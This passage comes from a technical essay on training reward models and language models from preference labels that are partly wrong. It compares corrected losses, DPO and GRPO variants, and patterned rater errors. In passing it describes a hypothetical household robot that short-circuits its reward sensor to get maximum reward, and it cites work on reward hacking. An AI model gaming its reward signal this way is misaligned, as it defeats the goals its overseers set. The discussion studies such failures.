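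Xu and colleagues rely on a common finding that deep networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, the scores can therefore reveal flips that the network has not yet memorised. Their method, which lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, fits the flip rates during this early period, then alternates between updating them and updating the language model. Once a network has memorised its labels, its scores can't identify flips, because every margin is large and positive and w is close to 1 for flipped and correct labels alike.

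Cao and colleagues estimate w by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first computes w for each label from the current scores. The second trains the model on a blend of the label and its reverse, in proportions w and 1 − w, and resets the estimated share of correct labels to the average w. They write that when w approaches zero, the reversed label dominates and "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference". That overstates the effect in the version they run, which recomputes w before each small update. At a margin of −3, the reversed label makes up 83% of the blend, but the model's scores already fit it almost completely, so its weight in the update is only 0.04. The recorded label makes up 17% of the blend and has a weight of 0.16. The difference is the 0.12 in the table, so the update still favours the recorded label. As long as the assumed flip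 rate is below 50%, w is larger than σ(z) and the direction never reverses. Xu and colleagues' method can reverse it, but only for pairs whose estimated flip rate exceeds 50%.

A doubted label therefore keeps a little influence, and if no other labels oppose it, the margin eventually turns positive. For example, if a single label has a margin of −3 and no other label affects it, training to the target of 0.17 raises the margin by 1.39, to −1.61. Recomputing w and training again raises it by another 1.39, and after the third round it is positive. In practice, other labels on similar pairs keep the margin at −3. The mixture loss can discount a flip only where the network has learned from enough of those labels to hold the margin in place.

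The same mechanism also reduces the weight of correct labels when the model is wrong. Suppose a reward model favours long answers, and a careful rater correctly marks a short one as better. If the margin is −3, the label has a weight of 0.12 under the mixture loss and 0.95 under the ordinary one, so the mixture loss corrects the model about eight times more slowly. At a margin of −5, it is about fifty times slower. The margin alone does not distinguish a rater's mistake from the model's. The smoothed and unbiased losses avoid this problem because they do not lower a label's weight for contradicting the model, but this also means they cannot single out flipped labels.

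### The price in data

Even a perfect correction leaves the developer with less information than clean labels would have given. Suppose 55% of raters truly prefer A, a lead of 10 points. Random flips at a rate of 20% shrink the expected split to 53 to 47, a lead of 6 points, while the chance variation in the count stays about the same. Since halving that variation takes four times as many labels, making up for the smaller lead takes (10/6)² times as many, or 2.8. The general formula is

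extra data needed = 1/(1 − 2ε)²

That comes to 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. By this measure, 1,000 labels with 200 flipped are worth about 360 clean ones, and 1,000 labels with 400 flipped are worth about 40.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for the unbiased loss. They bound how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best possible, and the number of labels needed to meet a given bound grows by the factor above. Natarajan and colleagues had already found the term behind this factor, 1/(1 − 2ε) for a single flip rate ε, in their 2013 bound for classifiers. The term reflects how steep the corrected loss is, and a steeper loss magnifies chance differences between samples.

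The factor compares two guarantees, so it may not match the extra data a developer would need in a given case. The proof covers log-linear language models, which roughly means that training adjusts only the last layer. It also assumes that the starting model's answers vary enough to cover the relevant differences. For a full neural network, the bound on the error in the model's parameters contains a term that doesn't shrink as the developer collects more labels.

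A better loss cannot remove the need for more labels either, because the flips have destroyed information. The mixture loss is the exact likelihood, so with many labels it handles random flips about as efficiently as any method can. At a 20% flip rate, it still needs 2.8 times as many labels for close pairs as it would without flips. For pairs with a true margin of 3, it needs about 11 times as many, because only about one label in 20 would go against the better answer without flips, and those few are now hard to distinguish from the flipped labels.

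### When the rate or the setting is wrong

All three formulas take ε as given, and a wrong value affects each differently. Suppose raters make no labeling errors but waver, choosing A 75% of the time. The true margin is 1.1. If a developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the unbiased and mixture losses both give a margin of 2.4, because they treat most of the votes for B as errors. The smoothed loss gives 0.62. If raters choose A 90% of the time, there are fewer votes for B than a 20% flip rate would produce, and the unbiased and mixture losses raise the margin without limit. Assuming too low a rate corrects only part of the error. For clear-cut pairs with a true rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 10%, both losses give a margin of 1.95, which is above the ordinary loss's 1.39 but still finite.

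In these examples the better answer still scores higher, but the gaps between scores are wrong. Those gaps matter later, when a language model is trained on the scores, because training balances gains in reward against a penalty for changing the model. Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. assume a known error rate in their proofs, but in practice they choose it by testing values on held-out data.

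Software adds another way to go wrong, because the same setting has controlled opposite corrections. Hugging Face told users in an older version of its documentation to set "label_smoothing" to the probability of a wrong label to get the conservative, smoothed loss. PyTorch's code also uses that name for the smoothed loss. In Hugging Face's current guide, *DPO Trainer*, "label_smoothing" is the flip probability for robust DPO, the unbiased loss, with 0.1 as a typical value. At 0.1, the smoothed loss subtracts 0.1 from every gradient weight, and the unbiased loss adds 0.125. A developer who copies the number from an old recipe without checking which loss it was for may move the scores in the wrong direction.

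## Does a known error rate help when errors are random?

Suppose that 90% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but random errors reverse a fifth of the labels. A keeps four fifths of its own votes and gains a fifth of B's, so it wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. A 60% preference shrinks to 56%. As long as the error rate ε is below one half, the majority stays on the same side, so a flexible model with plenty of labels for each pair will score the preferred answer higher whether or not it is told about the errors. The errors change only the size of the fitted margins, which fall from 2.20 and 0.41 to 1.05 and 0.24 for these two pairs.

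A known error rate can improve the ranking only where those conditions fail. They can fail when labels are scarce, when a large network memorises the flipped labels, or when a small network can't represent the true preferences. Even with unlimited labels, the ranking can be wrong for two answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose the true scores of answers A, B, C and D are 6, 5, 3 and 0, and raters have compared only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% of labels flipped, the ordinary loss puts A 1.4 points above D. It puts C 1.2 above D and B 1.0 above C, so B is 2.2 above D and outranks A. Flips shrink large margins the most, which hurts an answer whose lead rests on one lopsided comparison. A loss that uses the correct rate would recover the true scores and rank A first.

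The scale of the scores matters when the developer trains a language model on them. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(margin/β). If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model chooses the better one 90% of the time with the true margin of 2.20, but 74% of the time with the shrunken margin. The developer can offset much of this shrinkage without knowing ε by weakening the penalty. Cutting β to 0.48 restores the 90% preference and turns a 60% preference into 62%. The adjustment is less accurate for very clear preferences, and a 99% preference becomes 94%. Researchers should therefore also tune the penalty for the ordinary loss before they credit a corrected loss with an improvement, but few do.

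### Losses that need no error rate

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward rank-preserving if it puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. The paper proves that training a language model to the optimum on such a reward raises its average true reward, however distorted the reward's scale. The proof assumes that the starting model can produce every answer and that some answers are better than others. The result guarantees some improvement, but not the largest possible one.

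A symmetric loss keeps the order despite random flips. Its defining property is that the loss on a label and the loss on the reversed label always add up to the same constant, K. Averaged over flips, such a loss ℓ becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

With the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), the developer doesn't need to know ε. This loss is nearly 1 for a label that the model strongly contradicts and nearly 0 for one that it strongly supports. The losses for a label and its opposite always sum to 1, which isn't true of the ordinary loss. Random flips therefore multiply the clean sigmoid loss by a positive number and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum.

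The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.05 at a margin of 3 in either direction. As the assumed flip rate of the mixture loss nears 50%, its gradient weight approaches the same formula, apart from a constant factor. In the same limit, the unbiased loss approaches a different symmetric loss, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, which gives every label equal weight. These symmetric losses therefore train the model as though almost half the labels were wrong, and the guarantee is that the order comes out right if the true share is smaller.

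Under the sigmoid loss, the scores no longer reflect the strength of a preference. A pair that raters split 60 to 40 and a pair that they split 99 to 1 both push the margin up without limit. Training also corrects a confidently wrong model slowly, as it does under the mixture loss. The guarantee covers raters who err more often when the better answer comes first, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and only the average error rate matters. It does not cover errors that depend on what the answers contain.

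To see how much flipped labels hurt when data are limited, the team trained image networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should score higher. After 100 passes through the data, accuracy with the ordinary loss was 89.8% without added flips, 73.9% at ε = 0.2 and 58.3% at ε = 0.4. With the sigmoid loss it was 91.2%, 85.6% and 68.8%. Random flips don't change the order when labels are unlimited, so much of this decline probably comes from the limited data, particularly from memorising flipped labels over repeated passes. The team didn't test the losses that use ε, so the results don't show whether knowing the rate would have helped as much as the sigmoid loss did.

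### An early success on film reviews

The early evidence in favour of a known rate comes from Chowdhury and colleagues. They had GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, continue the openings of film reviews, with the aim of producing positive ones. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which runs from 0 to 1. The team kept only pairs of reviews whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and reversed each label with probability 0.4. They tested DPO and also a separate reward model followed by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean rewards at the end of training were:

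| Method | Clean labels, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, ordinary | 40% flipped, smoothed | 40% flipped, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In DPO, the unbiased loss undid all the damage from the wrong labels, while the smoothed loss did worse than no correction. Smoothing may have done worse because it shrinks the margins. When 40% of labels are flipped, clear-cut pairs that share one margin settle at 0.41 under the ordinary loss but only 0.08 under the smoothed loss. A DPO margin measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so smoothing barely changes the model. With a separate reward model, small margins matter less if later training rescales the scores, which may be why smoothing helped there.

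The ordinary loss might also have done better with more careful tuning. DPO's mean reward was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. Stopping at 200 steps would have closed almost half the gap to the unbiased loss. A smaller β might have closed more of it, because the same margin of 0.41 then corresponds to a larger change in the language model.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, HH-RLHF, without adding flips. They tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for the unbiased loss and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to the chosen answers in the dataset. For Llama-2-7b, with GPT-4 as the judge, this win rate improved on the starting model's by 45.8% under the ordinary loss, 39.2% under the smoothed loss and 51.2% under the unbiased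 loss. For GPT-2-large, with a Llama model as the judge, the figures were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. The smoothed loss came last both times, but it used the ε chosen for the unbiased loss.

### Later tests on real preference data

Nishimori and colleagues gave the unbiased loss the best information it could have, the exact share of labels they had flipped. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from a language model. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. These are the win rates, in percent:

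| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothed | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Unbiased, true rate | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Knowing the true error rate made practically no difference. At flip rates of 20% and 30%, the unbiased loss did slightly worse than the ordinary one on both datasets. One plausible reason is that the model saw the data only once, so it had little chance to memorise flipped labels. Margins also stay close to zero early in DPO. At such small margins, an error rate changes little besides the size of the training steps, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel that change because they rescale their steps.

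The sigmoid loss helped, and its advantage grew as the team flipped more labels, from 1.3 to 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. More than half of the final advantage was there before the team flipped any labels, perhaps because the original labels also contain errors. But all the methods used β = 0.1, even though the losses have different natural scales, so a better-tuned ordinary loss might have narrowed the gap.

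Smoothing has also had mixed results with separate reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained two small Gemma models, each on 40,000 and on 400,000 labels, without adding flips. Compared with the ordinary loss, smoothing changed accuracy on held-out labels from the same source by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. On RewardBench, it lost 3.4 points in one of the four cases and gained 0.9 to 2.4 in the others. The team's own reward model gained 2.2 to 5.4 points on the held-out labels without any assumed error rate. It builds each score from a small number of non-negative features, which makes it harder for the model to fit accidental patterns. It also beat the ordinary loss when 10% to 40% of labels were flipped, but the team did not include smoothing in that comparison.

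*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures what the ordinary loss achieves without any correction for wrong labels, which indicates how much a correction could add. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The team trained much smaller reward models on those labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true reward they reached rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of training labels. The same relation held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, although the fit was slightly looser, explaining 95% of the variation for the smallest model instead of 99%.

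Those altered labels came from the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, not from uniform flips, so the ordinary loss already allows for them. A developer who entered 0.336 as the flip rate would be correcting for flips that didn't happen. But √(log M) grows slowly, which suggests why uniform flips may also do limited harm to a large dataset. If 20% flips make 300,000 labels about as informative as 108,000 clean ones, √(log M) falls only from 3.55 to 3.40, so even a perfect correction would help little.

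### Corrections that only change the scale

An error rate can also enter later, when a language model learns from rewards that are sometimes wrong. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study rewards that mark an answer simply as right (1) or wrong (0). GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has the language model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a is the share of wrong answers that receive a 1 and b the share of right answers that receive a 0, the corrected reward is

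corrected reward = (recorded reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

On average this equals the true reward, for the same reason as with the unbiased loss. The team tested it by reversing known shares of rewards on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the correction raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 53.0% to 68.5%, and that of a Qwen model from 65.9% to 70.6%.

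The Llama result is suspiciously good, because the same model reached only 65.7% with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also reduces overfitting, but a simpler explanation is possible. These runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the group's spread. Subtracting the average cancels the −a in the correction formula, leaving only a division by 1 − a − b, which here doubles every reward. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for changing the model and doubling the step size. A run with uncorrected rewards, half the penalty and twice the step size would show whether knowing the error rates contributed anything more.

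Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, which also cancels the doubling. In that setup, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the Qwen model reached 75.4% accuracy with the correction alone and 75.7% without it. The team then replaced the spread of the recorded rewards with an estimate of the spread of the true rewards, and accuracy rose to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% for clean rewards. This version uses the error rates to make an adjustment that differs from prompt to prompt, so a single setting can't reproduce it.

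The method also worked with estimated rates. On problems with known answers, one existing reward model rejected 39% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. Correcting for this in Dr. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with another reward model, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. These are all error rates of finished reward models, so the results do not show that knowing the rate of wrong preference labels would help train a reward model.

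### When the assumed rate is wrong

For the two pairs from the start of this section, with 20% of labels flipped and plenty of data, the unbiased and mixture losses would lead to these estimates:

| Assumed flip rate | Estimate for the 90% preference | Estimate for the 60% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 56% |
| 10% | 80% | 58% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 25% | 98% | 62% |
| 30% | margin grows without limit | 65% |

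Any assumed error rate below 50% preserves the order of each pair, but overestimating the rate is worse than underestimating it. Guessing 10 points too low puts the stronger preference at 80%, which is still better than no correction. Guessing 10 points too high leaves no finite solution, because with a 30% flip rate the better answer could win at most 70% of comparisons, which is less than its observed share. When the estimate is uncertain, the lower end of the range is safer.

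This could easily happen with HH-RLHF. Chowdhury and colleagues selected an error rate of 0.1, which is close to the figure of about 11% that Song and colleagues' audit implies, but another published estimate is 39%. If the true rate is near 11%, training with an assumed rate of 39% would push up the margin without limit for every recognisable kind of pair on which more than 61% of labels agree.

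Corrected rewards in Dr. GRPO are less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the mistake only rescales the rewards. If a and b actually add up to 0.5 and the developer estimates 0.3, every difference between corrected rewards is 71% of its correct size, and the ranking of answers within each group stays the same.

### Deciding which labels to discount

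An error rate can also determine how many labels to drop, though not which ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes a method that compares each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and drops the share that fits worst. The method worked best when that share was roughly equal to the flip rate.

This study gave the ordinary loss a better chance to perform well than most studies do, because the team searched over learning rates and batch sizes and stopped training early to limit overfitting. Its labels rated single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two, and the team flipped some of them in the training data only. With the ordinary loss, the squared error of the predictions was 0.083, 0.120 and 0.089 on three datasets. A correction that builds estimated error rates into the loss, like the mixture loss, reduced it to 0.080,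 0.117 and 0.083. Dropping the worst-fitting labels reduced it to 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057. The comparison may put the correction at a disadvantage, since the study is mainly about errors that depend on the content of an answer.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents GAPO, a method that does not use an error rate. For each batch of pairs, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin. It then measures how far each pair's margin falls and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. The idea is that a preference learned only from a flipped label should be more fragile than one that many similar labels support. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per training step.

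In a test with 20% random flips, GAPO gave flipped pairs weights that were only 17% smaller on average, which is like reducing the flip rate from 20% to 17%. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% were flipped, so most of the labels GAPO discounted were correct.

Cho and colleagues also trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with different shares of labels flipped. They compared GAPO with ordinary DPO and with Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand wrong labels, but not with the smoothed or unbiased loss. These are the accuracies on the test set, in percent:

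| Flips | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| Random | Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 |
| Random | GAPO | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| By length | DPO | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| By length | Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| By length | GAPO | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

When labels were flipped at random, GAPO was the most accurate method at every flip rate, but it was no more robust than DPO. As the rate rose from 0% to 40%, GAPO's accuracy fell 7.0 points and DPO's fell 6.3. Results were similar for a larger model, Mistral-7B, on a benchmark of general instructions. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO's score fell from 35.7 to 27.8, while that of SimPO, a relative of DPO that GAPO builds on, fell from 32.1 to 25.1. GAPO seems to be a better training method in general, so it is hard to tell how much of its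 lead comes from handling wrong labels.

The length-based flips reversed labels to favour shorter answers. Random flips at a rate of 10% lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, and length-based flips at the same rate lowered it by nearly twelve. GAPO lost only 3.5 points at that rate, but at 40% it did no better than DPO, and both were close to guessing. Dr. DPO ranked fewer than half of the test pairs correctly.

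## When the errors follow a pattern

Length-based flips can do more damage than random ones. Random errors are scattered, so correct labels on similar pairs usually outnumber them. Patterned errors depend on the content of the answers, so they concentrate on similar pairs and can outnumber the correct labels there.

### An average of 16% that hides a 60%

Suppose raters label 1,000 clear-cut pairs of answers. They err 5% of the time on 800 of them. The other 200 pairs answer simple questions for which the shorter answer is better, but the raters like long answers and err 60% of the time. That makes 40 wrong labels in the first group and 120 in the second, or 16% overall. The developer measures this 16% rate correctly and builds it into the loss.

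On the simple questions, the labels favour the longer, worse answer by 60 to 40. With plenty of such labels, a flexible model would settle on these estimates:

| Loss | Estimated preference for the longer answer | Margin in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.41 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.16 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Unbiased or mixture, ε = 0.16 | 65% | 0.61 |

With the correct overall error rate, the unbiased and mixture losses do worse than no correction because they treat some of the minority's votes as errors, and on the simple questions the minority is right. Any assumed rate below 50% still ranks the longer answer first, and more labels from the same raters only increase the model's confidence in that ranking. A separate rate for the simple questions would solve the problem, since the mixture loss ranks the short answer first with ε = 0.6 for that group.

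A test on held-out labels from the same raters would not expose the mistake. A model that always picks the better answer matches 95% of the labels in the first group and 40% in the second, so it scores 84% overall. A model that has learned to favor long answers to simple questions scores 88%.

Knowing the exact overall error rate can reveal that the majority label is wrong in some group. If the majority were right in both groups, at most 12% of the labels could be wrong, so a true rate of 16% means that the majority is wrong in at least one. But the standard losses do not use this information, and a developer would need to know the rate to within a few points, while published estimates for the same dataset can differ by much more. With many kinds of pairs, the overall rate also would not identify which majority is wrong.

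### The same error rate, very different damage

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much it matters which labels are wrong. They trained simulated robots on comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program labelled the stretch with the higher true reward as better, and the team then reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels, with five training runs per setting. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, with 40% of labels reversed, the average final return (the total reward in one attempt) was 1,238 when the reversals were random, 2,907 when they followed one pattern, and 68 when they followed another.

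The team built eight patterns:

- The magnitude pattern reverses labels mainly where one movement uses much larger forces than the other and so looks unstable.
- Two similarity patterns reverse labels on the pairs that are most alike, either in their raw coordinates or in a compressed form that a neural network computes.
- The uncertainty pattern picks the pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores.
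- Three hybrids combine the uncertainty pattern with each of the others.
- An adversarial pattern uses the true rewards to choose the errors that should be hardest to detect.

Several of these patterns reverse every label below some threshold. At a 10% flip rate, a tenth of the pairs are then always mislabeled, which is a more extreme version of the two-group example.

Li and colleagues mainly tested RIME, a method for learning from wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that fit it, and reverses some that strongly disagree with it. This can't work on pairs where the model predicts 50 to 50, because a right label and a wrong one fit equally well. In the uncertainty pattern, the errors fall on exactly these pairs. Errors on pairs with similar raw coordinates often did less harm, probably because similar movements earn similar rewards.

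RIME's return was lower with patterned errors than with random ones in 65 of 96 cases, which covered the eight patterns, four flip rates and the three main tasks (a walking figure, a running half-cheetah and a walking quadruped). This happened in 83% of cases at a flip rate of 10% and in 46% at 20%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the quadruped with 10% random errors, the average return was 575 and the standard deviation was 270. The team also tried several weightings for the magnitude hybrid and reported an "optimum" one for each task and flip rate, which may exaggerate the harm from this pattern.

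The paper's most striking claim is that methods with no defence against wrong labels beat RIME in most settings. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three such methods, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and report that it was not the best in 94% of cases for the half-cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the quadruped. The final returns in their tables support a weaker claim. Excluding the adversarial pattern, for which the tables include only RIME, at least one of the three methods beat RIME in 24 of 28 cases for the half-cheetah, 13 of 28 for the walker and 8 of 28 for the quadruped. In total, RIME lost to at least one of them in 45 of 84 cases, a narrow majority. In separate comparisons, RIME beat PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 cases and RUNE in 51.

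RIME had no clear lead against random errors either, coming first in 6 of 12 cases. So the tables don't show that patterns cancelled an advantage it otherwise had. They do show that it can fail badly under particular patterns. These are average returns for the half-cheetah, its worst task:

| Errors | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | RIME | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
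| Random | RUNE | 655 | 632 | 456 | 296 |
| Magnitude | RIME | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Magnitude | RUNE | 673 | 553 | 370 | 123 |
| Uncertainty | RIME | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | RUNE | 654 | 613 | 413 | 211 |
| Uncertainty and similarity (raw coordinates) | RIME | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Uncertainty and similarity (raw coordinates) | RUNE | 625 | 600 | 353 | 240 |

Li and colleagues designed these patterns, but they also studied errors that arise on their own. They asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a language model that can read images, to judge which of two pictures was closer to a goal. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of the comparisons wrong. A controller trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, against −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. The labels were usable because most of the mistakes were on pairs in which the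 pole leaned at almost the same angle, where a wrong label does little to distort the learned reward.

In the other task, a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, and even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time. Its mistakes also tended to fall on similar pictures, but some came from things it failed to see. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, and the model judged it out of view. None of the robots learned this task, whether they were trained with the model's errors or random ones. The evidence for a pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on inspected examples and only one training run for each of the larger models.

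### Letting the flip rate vary from pair to pair

If errors depend on content, a learner could try to estimate a flip rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues do this with flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which they published at the AAAI conference in 2026. It keeps the mixture loss but replaces the single ε with a small logistic model:

ε(pair) = σ(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆h₆)

The six features h are the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and implicit rewards. Training fits the constant b and the weights w along with the language model.

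Using a separate error rate for each group changes the gradient weights from the first training step. With a single rate of 16%, every label on a pair of responses that the model scores equally has a weight of 0.34. With the correct rates for the two groups, a label in the first group has a weight of 0.45, and a label on a simple question has a weight of −0.10, which pushes the model away from the preference the rater recorded.

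To test the method, Xu and colleagues drew a random logistic model of such features and reversed every label to which it gave a flip probability of 0.8 or more, adjusting it to reach the flip rate they wanted. They then trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy on unaltered test labels, in percent, was:

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
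| Smoothed loss | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased loss | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, the losses that assume a single flip rate are close to chance accuracy, while FA-DPO's accuracy has fallen by about two points. With Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, against 65.0% for ordinary DPO. The quality of the answers depended less on the method. A language model compared Pythia's answers with those from before preference training. At 40% flips, FA-DPO won 69.8% of the comparisons and ordinary DPO won 64.4%. Without added flips, they won 66.9% and 67.0%.

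The test suits FA-DPO well because the artificial errors had the mathematical form that the method assumes and filled a recognisable region in which every label was wrong. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but it is still unknown whether the method can find real raters' errors.

FA-DPO also can't represent the simplest kind of length bias. Its features are the same whichever answer the rater chose, because the order of a pair is arbitrary. It can learn that raters often err when the two answers differ a lot in length, but not that a label for the longer answer is more likely to be wrong than a label for the shorter one. In the two-group example, it would succeed only if the simple questions could be recognized in some other way, for instance because both answers tended to be short.

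Learning the flip rates and the preferences together has a deeper problem. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly to the right values if the features are varied enough and the model already predicts the true preferences. But a model that already did so would hardly need the correction. In practice, they first fit the flip rates to a half-trained model. On a second dataset, with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% with this warm-up and 77 to 85% without it. But the warm-up helps only if the network learns the true preferences before the errors, and it may well learn a habit of preferring long answers first, because that habit is a general pattern.

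### Why the labels alone cannot settle it

On the simple questions, 60% of labels favour the longer answer. This could be because the shorter answer is better and raters err 60% of the time, or because the longer answer is better and they err 40% of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels. The same is true for any pair of answers. If p is the chance that an error-free rater prefers answer A, the mixture formula gives the same result when p is replaced with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε.

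*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of symmetry to prove an impossibility result. An agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, which may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

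The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward of a state is r in the first world, it is 1 − r in the second, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Over t steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Therefore, no agent can cut its worst-case regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the truth, to less than half that of the worst possible agent.

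This first result is not very surprising, because it allows any kind of corruption. For the second, Everitt and colleagues tell the agent that at most q states are corrupt, and they make the environment easy. The agent can reach every state, stay where it likes, and find high rewards in many places. It reasons by Bayes' rule, treats observed rewards only as evidence, and tries to maximise the true reward. Even with q = 2, for some sets of possible worlds its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

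The reason is that the agent, after seeing every reward, settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs. The same observations could come from another world where that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked poor has the highest. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the limit of q allows it.

Preference labels have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A known error rate of 16% rules out the possibility that every preference is reversed, since 84% of the labels would then be wrong. But preferences could still be reversed on some kinds of pairs. We could rule that out by assuming that raters are right more often than not on every kind of pair, but a low average error rate can't establish that.

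These are worst-case results, and a limit on the amount of corruption can still help a cautious agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among the states that look good instead of seeking the one that looks best. If 100 states have high observed rewards and at most two are corrupt, the agent ends up in a corrupt one at most 2% of the time. This approach requires good states to be much more common than corrupt ones, and it changes how the agent uses the reward but not what the agent has learned about the reward.

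The other remedy is richer data. If the agent can observe a state's reward from other states, it can learn the true reward when one of those other states is known to be safe, or when there are more than 2q of them, so that a majority must be right. This works for faulty sensors, which fail in particular places. Everitt and colleagues note that human misjudgements probably require other assumptions, and the two-group example supports this. If three raters independently judge a simple question and each errs 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 65% of the time.

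A judge who does not share the raters' bias can catch the errors it causes, but such a judge is expensive, so a developer needs to know where to use one. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes detectors that flag the contexts in which feedback is unreliable. In its bound, the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the share of those contexts that the detector catches, so a detector that catches half of them would need about twice as many queries as a perfect one. One design trains a preference model, checks it on a separately audited sample and learns to recognise where its errors are large. Another flags contexts on which two models disagree, but if both learned from raters who like long answers, both will prefer long answers even to simple questions, and the detector will miss those contexts.

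### Modelling what raters could not see

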